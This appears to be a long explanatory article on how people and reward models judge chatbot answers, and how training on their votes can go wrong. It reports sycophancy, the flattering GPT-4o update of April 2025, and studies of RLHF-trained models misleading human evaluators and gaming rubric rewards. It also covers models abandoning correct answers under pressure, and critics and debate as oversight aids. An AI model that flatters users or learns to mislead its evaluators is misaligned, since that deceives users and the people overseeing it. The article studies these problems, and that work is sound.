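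Among people who posted their results on social media, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. These people were not a representative sample, and those with a surprising result may have been more likely to post it. A single visitor's result is also weak evidence of their preference. Over 20 rounds, someone who prefers GPT-5 55% of the time has only a 59% chance of picking it more often, with a 25% chance of picking GPT-4o more often and a 16% chance of a tie.

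The instruction to write short, plain answers also removed much of what people had complained about. A user who missed GPT-4o's warmth might prefer GPT-5 in the blind test and still want the old model back. GPT-5 made fewer factual errors, especially when it reasoned first, but neither the complaints nor the blind test can show whether users noticed.

### Expert prompts in 2026

Arena's more recent figures suggest that users still see differences between strong models. Peter Gostev of Arena presented some of them in a talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026). He looked only at contests between the top 25 models. Users marked both answers as bad in 17% to 20% of votes before reasoning models appeared, in about 12% after o1, and in about 9% by early 2026.

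These figures don't contradict the study by Chen and colleagues, because that study held the models fixed, while Gostev's top 25 changes whenever a better model comes out. Models may have started to improve faster than people's standards rose, or standards may have stopped rising. Gostev thinks expectations and prompts both kept changing, which could explain why dissatisfaction sometimes increased.

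People rejected both answers more often on what Arena calls expert prompts. For expert prompts in software, the rejection rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law.

Expert prompts can also separate models that look the same to the general public. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 on general prompts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 5-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 50.7% of the votes, and a 105-point gap means about 65%. By Lee's rule, detecting the difference would take about 51,000 votes on general prompts and about 120 on expert ones.

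The two groups were not judging the same answers, so the results don't show that experts can see a difference that ordinary users miss. Arena describes the category as prompts from expert contributors, while Gostev says Arena classifies the prompts to find harder, more realistic tasks. Neither description means that Arena verified the voters' expertise. Hard prompts may bring out larger differences between models, which a layperson might notice too.

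LMArena attributes the gap to experts' higher standards. That explanation is incomplete, because higher standards should mainly produce more "both are bad" votes. To separate two models, voters also have to recognise which answer is better, or at least prefer it for a consistent reason.

*BigCodeArena* (2025) compares experts with the site's users more directly, because both judged the same conversations. Two programmers, each with more than five years of experience, ran the code from 470 sessions without seeing the original votes. They agreed with those votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). But everyone could run the code, and many of the original voters were presumably programmers, so we can infer little from this result about patients judging medical advice.

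Votes can still separate some current models on long tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), people compared reports that AI models had written after analysing data. They preferred Claude Opus 5's report in 88.5% of its 366 comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 78.6% of its own. The opponents included weaker models, so these percentages don't show how well people could tell the two leaders apart. They also don't show how often people preferred the more accurate report.

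## Training models on preferences when raters miss errors

When a developer trains a model on people's votes, the model can learn to produce whatever those people mistake for quality. The reward model learns to predict the votes. Neither it nor the training that follows checks whether an answer is true, so information about truth reaches the model only if the voters had it.

### How a hidden error goes unpenalised

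The usual reward model gives each answer a score *r*. It assumes that the gap between two scores determines *P*, the share of people who choose answer A over answer B:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

Two answers with equal scores each get half the votes, and a gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring one 60%.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about doses of medicine, and the raters can't tell a right dose from a wrong one but choose a confident answer over a tentative one 60% of the time. A reward model trained to match these choices scores confident answers 0.41 higher than tentative ones, and scores right and wrong answers the same.

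*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the next step. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With *β* = 5, training multiplies the ratio of confident to tentative answers by about 7.6.

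| Answer | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, tentative | 40% | 0 | 9% |
| Right, confident | 40% | 0.41 | 71% |
| Wrong, tentative | 10% | 0 | 2% |
| Wrong, confident | 10% | 0.41 | 18% |

Preference training has raised the chatbot's average score, but the chatbot is still right 80% of the time. The share of its wrong answers that carry a sign of doubt has fallen from half to about 12%, so users less often see a warning that might have prompted them to check.

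Accuracy can also change by accident. Suppose that tentative answers were right 90% of the time and confident ones 70%, perhaps because the chatbot hedged when it had considered the exceptions. The same training would then lower accuracy from 80% to 72%. If the confident answers were the more accurate ones, accuracy would rise to 88%. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule, which is that for any given prompt

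change in the rate of a behaviour = Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / E[exp(*βr*)].

Here *g* is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance and the average (E) are taken over the answers the chatbot wrote before training. A behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it tend to get high scores, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

A few raters who catch errors help, but perhaps not enough. As in the earlier voting example, if only a tenth of raters recognise the wrong dose and the rest judge by tone, a confident wrong answer still beats a tentative right one. But when two answers are equally confident, the right one wins narrowly, so training would reward accuracy a little, provided the chatbot can be accurate.

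### What raters and reward models favour

Raters sometimes choose a false answer even when they know it is false. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) showed 74 people pairs of ChatGPT answers. One version struck out the false statements and put the true ones in bold, while the other left everything unmarked. People chose the unmarked version about 60% of the time. Another 71 people saw answers about recent events that ChatGPT had no information about. In almost 70% of cases, they chose a confident false answer over one that admitted ignorance, even though the instructions identified the false one.

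The first result may mostly reflect appearance, since both versions contained the same falsehoods and participants described the unmarked one as neater. When the researchers had people judge, after each choice, whether a sentence was true, the preference for unmarked answers fell to 51%. The preference for confident falsehoods stayed at 68%, which is harder to dismiss. Participants earned 50 cents for the task and had no use for the answers, though. When asked, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, but a developer who trained on their choices would still reward the falsehoods.

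Agreement with the user can also pass for quality. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it pleases users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common. On the others it made agreement less common, so optimising for the score helped on most questions.

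They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. Users of ChatGPT and Arena rate answers to their own questions. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

Reward models can also be more biased than the people they learn from. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more jargon-heavy or more list-like, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority view of three people on each pair of answers. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, but their preference for lists was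 much closer to the human preference.

The training data is part of the cause. When only one of two answers used jargon, human raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Some of those answers may have been better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to favor the jargon itself. After researchers added training examples in which the exaggerated answer loses, the model's disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

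Developers may not notice that raters' votes are poor. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. Nine people reported none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed and said nothing. The experiment shows that participants' first choices were weakly held, not that they were wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly found that identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other.

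Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the votes reversed. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank a pair of answers as people did. Reversing 10% of the votes lowered that rate by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice. But reversing between a sixth and a third of the votes, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. With half the votes reversed, the data contained no information about preference, and the scores tended to follow the length of the answers instead.

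### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably helped make a product worse. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including some to memory and data freshness. Another was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

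OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

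An A/B test of this kind measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, among other things. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good results in the test were weak evidence that the model had improved. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of that signal.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

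This account comes from OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs signal, so the size of the signal's effect is unknown. The quick reversal also doesn't show that subtler problems would be caught as fast. Gushing praise is easy to recognise once millions of people see it, but a wrong drug dose in a pleasantly worded answer might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

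### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose the right answer from two options to a question about a long passage. They could read the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could run it. The researchers compared small models before and after RLHF, using cases that both versions got wrong.

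| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's abstract are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. The models' accuracy barely improved. In the reading task, they argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

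Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this result for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training process was far from standard, although the original paper presents it as standard. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage. The model in training was given only the opening, which, by an AI model's estimate, didn't contain enough to determine the answer for 86% to 88% of the questions. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to penalise it for wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, as its answer to about 98% of the questions.

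They then corrected the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped, did not return. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but some other difference must also have contributed to the original result.

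According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either. That is true of many raters, but Wen's paper doesn't mention the limits. A rater who lacks time to read everything is also in a different position from a chatbot that can't see the text it must answer questions about.

The correction is incomplete too, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. They found milder faults in the programming task. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, and a cap on length may have encouraged dense code. These faults could have inflated the programming result, but nobody has shown that they produced it.

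The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. It shows what can happen when the reward barely depends on the truth, as in the medicine example when no rater can recognise a wrong dose. But the study is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, and its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be. Wen and colleagues themselves found that models rewarded for correctness became more accurate, and that their wrong answers misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment measures how far models act on it.

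### What developers use besides lay votes

Developers can avoid some of these problems by rewarding something other than popularity. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says it tries to reward correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its published rules, as well as answers that users like, but it doesn't say how much weight each one gets.

Some tasks can be checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual methods, which are to compare a maths answer with the known solution or to run a program against a set of tests. A confident tone does not raise the score, but these checks need a known answer or thorough tests. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study was also automatic, and a faulty program could earn full marks because the reward used only the two simplest tests.

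For other subjects, companies pay people who know more than the average voter. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports on start-ups that hire white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. The workforce behind tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini includes underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Expertise helps only if people have the time to use it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that data workers in the United States face time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria and inadequate training.

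Experts can also list what a good answer needs, in what researchers call a rubric, so that a computer can apply their judgement to many answers. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use rubrics from subject experts as rewards where no automatic check exists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable, and an AI model decides which criteria an answer meets. Treating all weights as positive, the reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria met and the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

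A rubric for the medicine question might give 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for advising people who take other medicines to ask a pharmacist, and −2 for claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. A tentative answer with the right dose and no mention of a pharmacist scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, where the 2 is credit for not overstating certainty. A confident answer with the wrong dose that does mention a pharmacist scores 3/10 = 0.3. The rubric therefore ranks the answer with the right dose higher, even though lay raters preferred the confident one.

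This works only if the AI model doing the marking recognises the wrong dose. If it marks the dose as correct, the confident answer scores 0.8 and wins again. Training will also neglect anything important that the rubric leaves out. Rubrics seem to work best alongside other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

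AI models can also replace the voters. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has an AI judge compare two answers by reasoning from written principles, which removes the need for a reward model trained on votes. AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but they have biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Wu tested whether 13 AI models would stick to their choices, and under explicit social pressure the typical model changed its choice in 91.4% of cases. Automated training doesn't have to put that pressure on the judge, so the bias toward flattery is probably the more serious problem for training.

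### What user feedback adds

The case for listening to users is stronger when they say what is wrong instead of just clicking. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such comments help a model fix mistakes. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had an AI model write four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the error.

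The researchers also used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded about half. For example, they excluded a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

A stronger AI model then compared the two revisions of each answer. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't.

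| Who revised the answers | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for the smaller model on planted errors. Feedback helped in every row, yet the judge often failed to prefer the answer improved by it. A developer who relied on this judge might conclude that user feedback was worthless. The judge's ties counted as failures here, so 54.6% is somewhat better than it looks.

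The judge did better when it compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, preferring the original at least 96% of the time. Those pairs differed in little except the error, while two separate revisions differ in many ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a larger share of the changes in revisions made without feedback were to style, and these changes seem to have influenced the judge. When people tried the same comparisons, they also found them very hard because the answers were so long and varied.

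Some of the benefit is unsurprising, because the simulated comments explained how to fix the error. But comments that only pointed out the problem also helped, and just saying the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. A user who suspects a mistake but can't correct it may therefore improve the answer by objecting.

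The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. An AI model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed strongly with a human check on planted errors but only weakly on real complaints. The models in the study also used the feedback only to revise their answers and weren't trained on it, though the researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training.

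The simulated users objected only when something was wrong, but real users sometimes object to correct answers, and a model that gives way to them would show the sycophancy OpenAI was trying to avoid. The real complaints came only from people who noticed a problem and mentioned it. If users stop doing that as errors become rarer, developers will have fewer complaints to learn from, and an AI judge may not make up for the loss.

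## Building assistants that people can still challenge

Suppose a tenant doubts a chatbot's claim that she must give two months' notice, and asks whether it is sure. She learns nothing from its response if it changes its answer whenever anyone objects, or if it never changes its answer. She learns something from objecting only if the chatbot gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### What an "Are you sure?" achieves

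*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how ten models of the time responded to being challenged. In its FlipFlop experiment, each model chose between fixed options and then faced a challenge that contained no argument. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because most of the first answers were right, so there were more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

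Models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?", although the longer version adds no evidence.

Such challenges can help if the model can write enough to reason through its reply. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B, one of the four, could write only 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in response, it fixed 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Laban and colleagues had capped replies at 200 tokens, which may explain some of their poor results, though their models were also older.

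Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *k* the share of right answers it gives up. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenges helped.

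A model that is right 95% of the time would be above that threshold. With the same *c* and *k*, challenging all its answers would lower its accuracy by about 11 points. To break even, it could give up at most 2.3% of its right answers, and a 99% accurate model at most 0.4%. So as models improve, an empty challenge remains worthwhile only if they give up right answers much less often.

People mostly challenge answers they doubt, which helps, but not enough to prevent a loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, 21% of a person's doubts about the 95% model were correct, compared with 5% of their doubts about the 99% model. At Qwen3-4B's rates, challenging only the doubted answers would lower those answers' accuracy by about 2 points for the 95% model and 11 points for the 99% model. These estimates assume that the user accepts the model's last answer. A user who treats a changed answer as a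 reason to check the lease loses much less accuracy.

An empty challenge may also work better on some questions than others. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on short factual questions, empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but did not help them correct wrong ones. That is plausible, since more reasoning can fix a calculation error but can't supply a date the model never learned.

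### How current models respond to objections

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models with stronger objections. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated visual puzzles with exact answers. When a model answered correctly, the researchers usually told it that some wrong answer was correct, and when it answered wrongly, they usually told it the right answer. Some objections came with a reason, and some only expressed doubt. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it low for most models.

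*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) used 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model received a student's correct solution. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. Most of the models had more room to reason than in the other study. The table shows the six models that appear in both studies.

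| Model | Puzzles: gave up a right answer | Puzzles: fixed a wrong answer | Trusses: confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 37% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 52% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 61% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 60% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65% | 60% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 60% | 80.0% |

On the puzzles, DeepSeek, Luna and Sonnet gave up right answers at least as often as they fixed wrong ones. If half of a user's objections are correct, Gemini's first answer was wrong in about 82% of the cases where it switches to the user's answer. For Luna the figure is about 48%, so its switching gives the user almost no evidence about whether its first answer was wrong. If only 5% of the objections are correct, the figure for Gemini drops to about 19%. A very accurate model's agreement is therefore not proof that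 the user caught an error.

Gemini's firmness also makes it less responsive to correct objections. It fixed 22% of its wrong answers when the researchers asked for a final answer without objecting, and telling it the answer was wrong raised that share by only 15 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the objection added 58 points. Some models were also firmer when the answer was plainly visible. Grok 4.6 gave up 2% of its right answers about what was directly visible, but 26% when asked what would happen if part of the scene changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up at least about two thirds of its right answers on every kind of question.

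On the truss problems, the best models rarely gave in to pressure. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution on 1.6% of the problems it had solved by itself, while GLM-5.3-Flash did so on half. Even models that were good at the subject could reject correct work. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems, then rejected correct solutions to a quarter of those. The researchers didn't test how often models reject correct work when nobody pressures them, so some of these rejections may be ordinary mistakes. The models may have done better on trusses because they could reason for longer, but the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

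A change that makes a model less likely to give up right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. When Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its accuracy did not change. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test. When Lee let models reason at length, giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones looked more like separate tendencies, so developers may be able to reduce the first without losing the second.

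### An apology is not a correction

A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies that 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave to objections. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance with praise or an apology, but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of replies included an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. The tenant might read that she is right and that the chatbot is sorry, and miss that its answer is still two months.

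On the factual questions, the models were usually right to keep their claims, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. The study therefore shows little about how models behave when they are wrong. The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while the much smaller DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. An AI model sorted the replies, and it agreed closely with a human expert about apologies but less closely about how much a claim had changed.

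### How to question an answer

Two studies suggest that users should avoid telling the model what they think. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that naming an answer in an objection made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to give that answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models accepted the same counterargument more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they had to judge it side by side with their original answer. Detailed reasoning in the counterargument also made them more likely to accept it, even when the reasoning was wrong.

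So the tenant would do better to start a new conversation, paste in the clause and ask how much notice it requires. If she has two readings in mind, she can present both without saying which is hers. She has to repeat every relevant fact, such as when the lease began, because the new conversation may not carry over what she said before.

She can also ask what supports the answer. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, models kept their claims more often when the user questioned the evidence than they did on average, by about 5 points on factual questions and 9 on advice. Asking for support therefore seems less likely than a flat denial to make a model abandon a right answer. But only 12% of all replies cited a named source, while 56% offered reasoning alone. She may have to ask for the source explicitly, and she should then open it, since models sometimes invent references.

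If the answer is long, asking for its weakest step tells the user where to start checking. None of these studies tested that request, but Apostolakis and colleagues tested something close to it. When a student asked whether a flawed solution was correct, the models identified the faulty step in 90% to 100% of cases. The task was easy because each flawed solution had a single planted error, nearly always in the first or second step. But the same models often reported nonexistent errors in correct work when the student insisted there was one, so asking which step is least certain is probably safer than asking where the mistake is.

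Telling a model not to flatter users is unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 side against the user in disputes with another person. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that a similar instruction did not consistently protect right answers in three Chinese models. Having the model work through the opposite assumption seems more promising. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), this brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, though one model that already tended to go against users did so even more. The tenant could ask what the chatbot would say if she had assumed one month, and then if she had assumed three.

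### Why a second model is only partly independent

People who check an answer with a second chatbot hope it won't make the same mistake. Suppose two models each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 0.3% of the cases where they agree. But models learn from much of the same text and tend to fail on the same questions. If the second model repeats 40% of the first one's errors, both are wrong in about 2.1% of the cases where they agree. That is lower than the 5% error rate of one model alone, but more than seven times the rate for independent errors.

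Disagreement between the two models is more useful to the user than agreement. In this example, they disagree on 6% of questions, and each is wrong in half of those cases. The user doesn't know which one to believe, but does know that the question is well worth checking.

A second model that checks an answer should give its own before it sees the first model's. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong solutions written by another model misled models solving probability exercises more than other kinds of wrong suggestion did. Jawaid and colleagues also showed models the answers of three other models. Real answers, which often differed from one another, helped every model fix errors, and half of the models gave up no more right answers than they would have without seeing the others' answers. But when the researchers invented three identical wrong answers, the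 models gave up 10 to 61 percentage points more of their right answers.

Where a user can consult a source that doesn't share the models' training, such as a lease, a timetable or a pharmacist, they will usually learn more from consulting it once than from several rounds of argument with a chatbot.

### Doubts, refusals and warnings

Users can't do all of this for every answer, so designers have tried to make the doubtful ones stand out, for example by having the chatbot state how sure it is. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and it expresses doubt about 20 of the wrong answers and 38 of the right ones. About a third of the doubtful answers are then wrong, compared with 3% of the rest. A user who checks only the 58 doubtful answers finds 20 of the 50 errors.

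The other 30 errors come with no warning, though, and a user who has learned to rely on the chatbot's warnings may be less likely to catch them. The wording of a warning may also matter. Wolczynski and colleagues cite an experiment on information searches in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person.

A chatbot could instead decline to answer those 58 questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions would rise from 95% to about 97%, but users would lose 38 right answers. They would also lose the chance to decide for themselves whether a doubtful answer was good enough, as it may well be for a film quiz but isn't for a drug dose.

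Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In their finance experiment, with 455 participants, some people used an AI that advised on every decision, and others used one that withheld advice on two decisions the researchers picked at random. Everyone then received advice on two later decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38% if it hadn't. For everyone else, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

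The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. This helped them because the advice was always sound and they had been rejecting too much of it. But the experiment couldn't test whether they would catch bad advice. An AI that sometimes declines may seem more careful than it is, so people might also accept more of its errors.

A standing warning that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but it appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it may remind people to check without showing them what to check. In the review by Blanchard and colleagues, general skepticism did little to protect people from specific false claims, while source links tended to help. A link gives the user a page to compare with a particular claim. However, opening the page takes time, and a user who doesn't open it may take the link itself as proof.

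### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make users think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 214 people. An AI wrote a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and a second had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

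People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors and wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance without adding mental load, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The assumptions group overlooked reliably fewer errors than the what-if group, but not reliably fewer than the control group. The differences in wrongly rejected drafts could all be due to chance.

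After adjusting for the tasks and for people's traits, the researchers found that the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half the control group's, which contradicts the simple averages. The prompt at least doesn't seem to add mental load, which didn't differ reliably between the groups. But the experiment doesn't show that the prompt works better than no prompt.

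An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues better supports the idea behind such prompts. As Ghosh and colleagues describe it, prompts that made people consider the AI's advice more carefully reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Timing could matter too. Ghosh's participants had read and rated the draft before they saw the prompt, and the experiments on accepting AI answers suggest that it may be easier to judge an answer before absorbing it. A chatbot could ask for the user's own guess first, at least on questions where the user is likely to have one.

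### Critics and debates

AI can also help people judge AI answers. A model used this way, called a critic, points out flaws in an answer. In the truss results, even models that solved only two thirds of the problems found nearly all the errors planted in other solutions. But many of the same models also reported errors in correct work once someone insisted it contained one, and a critic told to find a fault may do the same.

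Suppose a critic reads 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. It flags 9 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 99 of the right ones. A user who checks all 108 flagged answers finds 9 errors. In the earlier example, a user of an equally accurate model who checked the answers they doubted made 104 checks and found 5 errors. The critic therefore helps a user who checks what it flags, but a user who rejects every flagged answer without checking loses 99 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones.

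In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They hoped the arguments would break a hard question into smaller parts that a judge could assess. In a 2024 experiment by Anthropic, two models had read part of a science fiction story and the judge had not. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that debate also helped AI judges on other tasks, including college-level mathematics and science questions. Later that year, a New York University group reported that training the debaters to win made AI judges more accurate.

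These figures are for AI judges and for models that are now old, so they don't show how much a person would gain today. In a 2022 study that Quanta also describes, people who read AI arguments for different answers to a hard test did no better than people without AI help. Most of the questions in the 2024 experiments had clear right answers, unlike many that people ask chatbots. The AI judges also favoured longer arguments and were influenced by which debater spoke last, and people may well have similar weaknesses.

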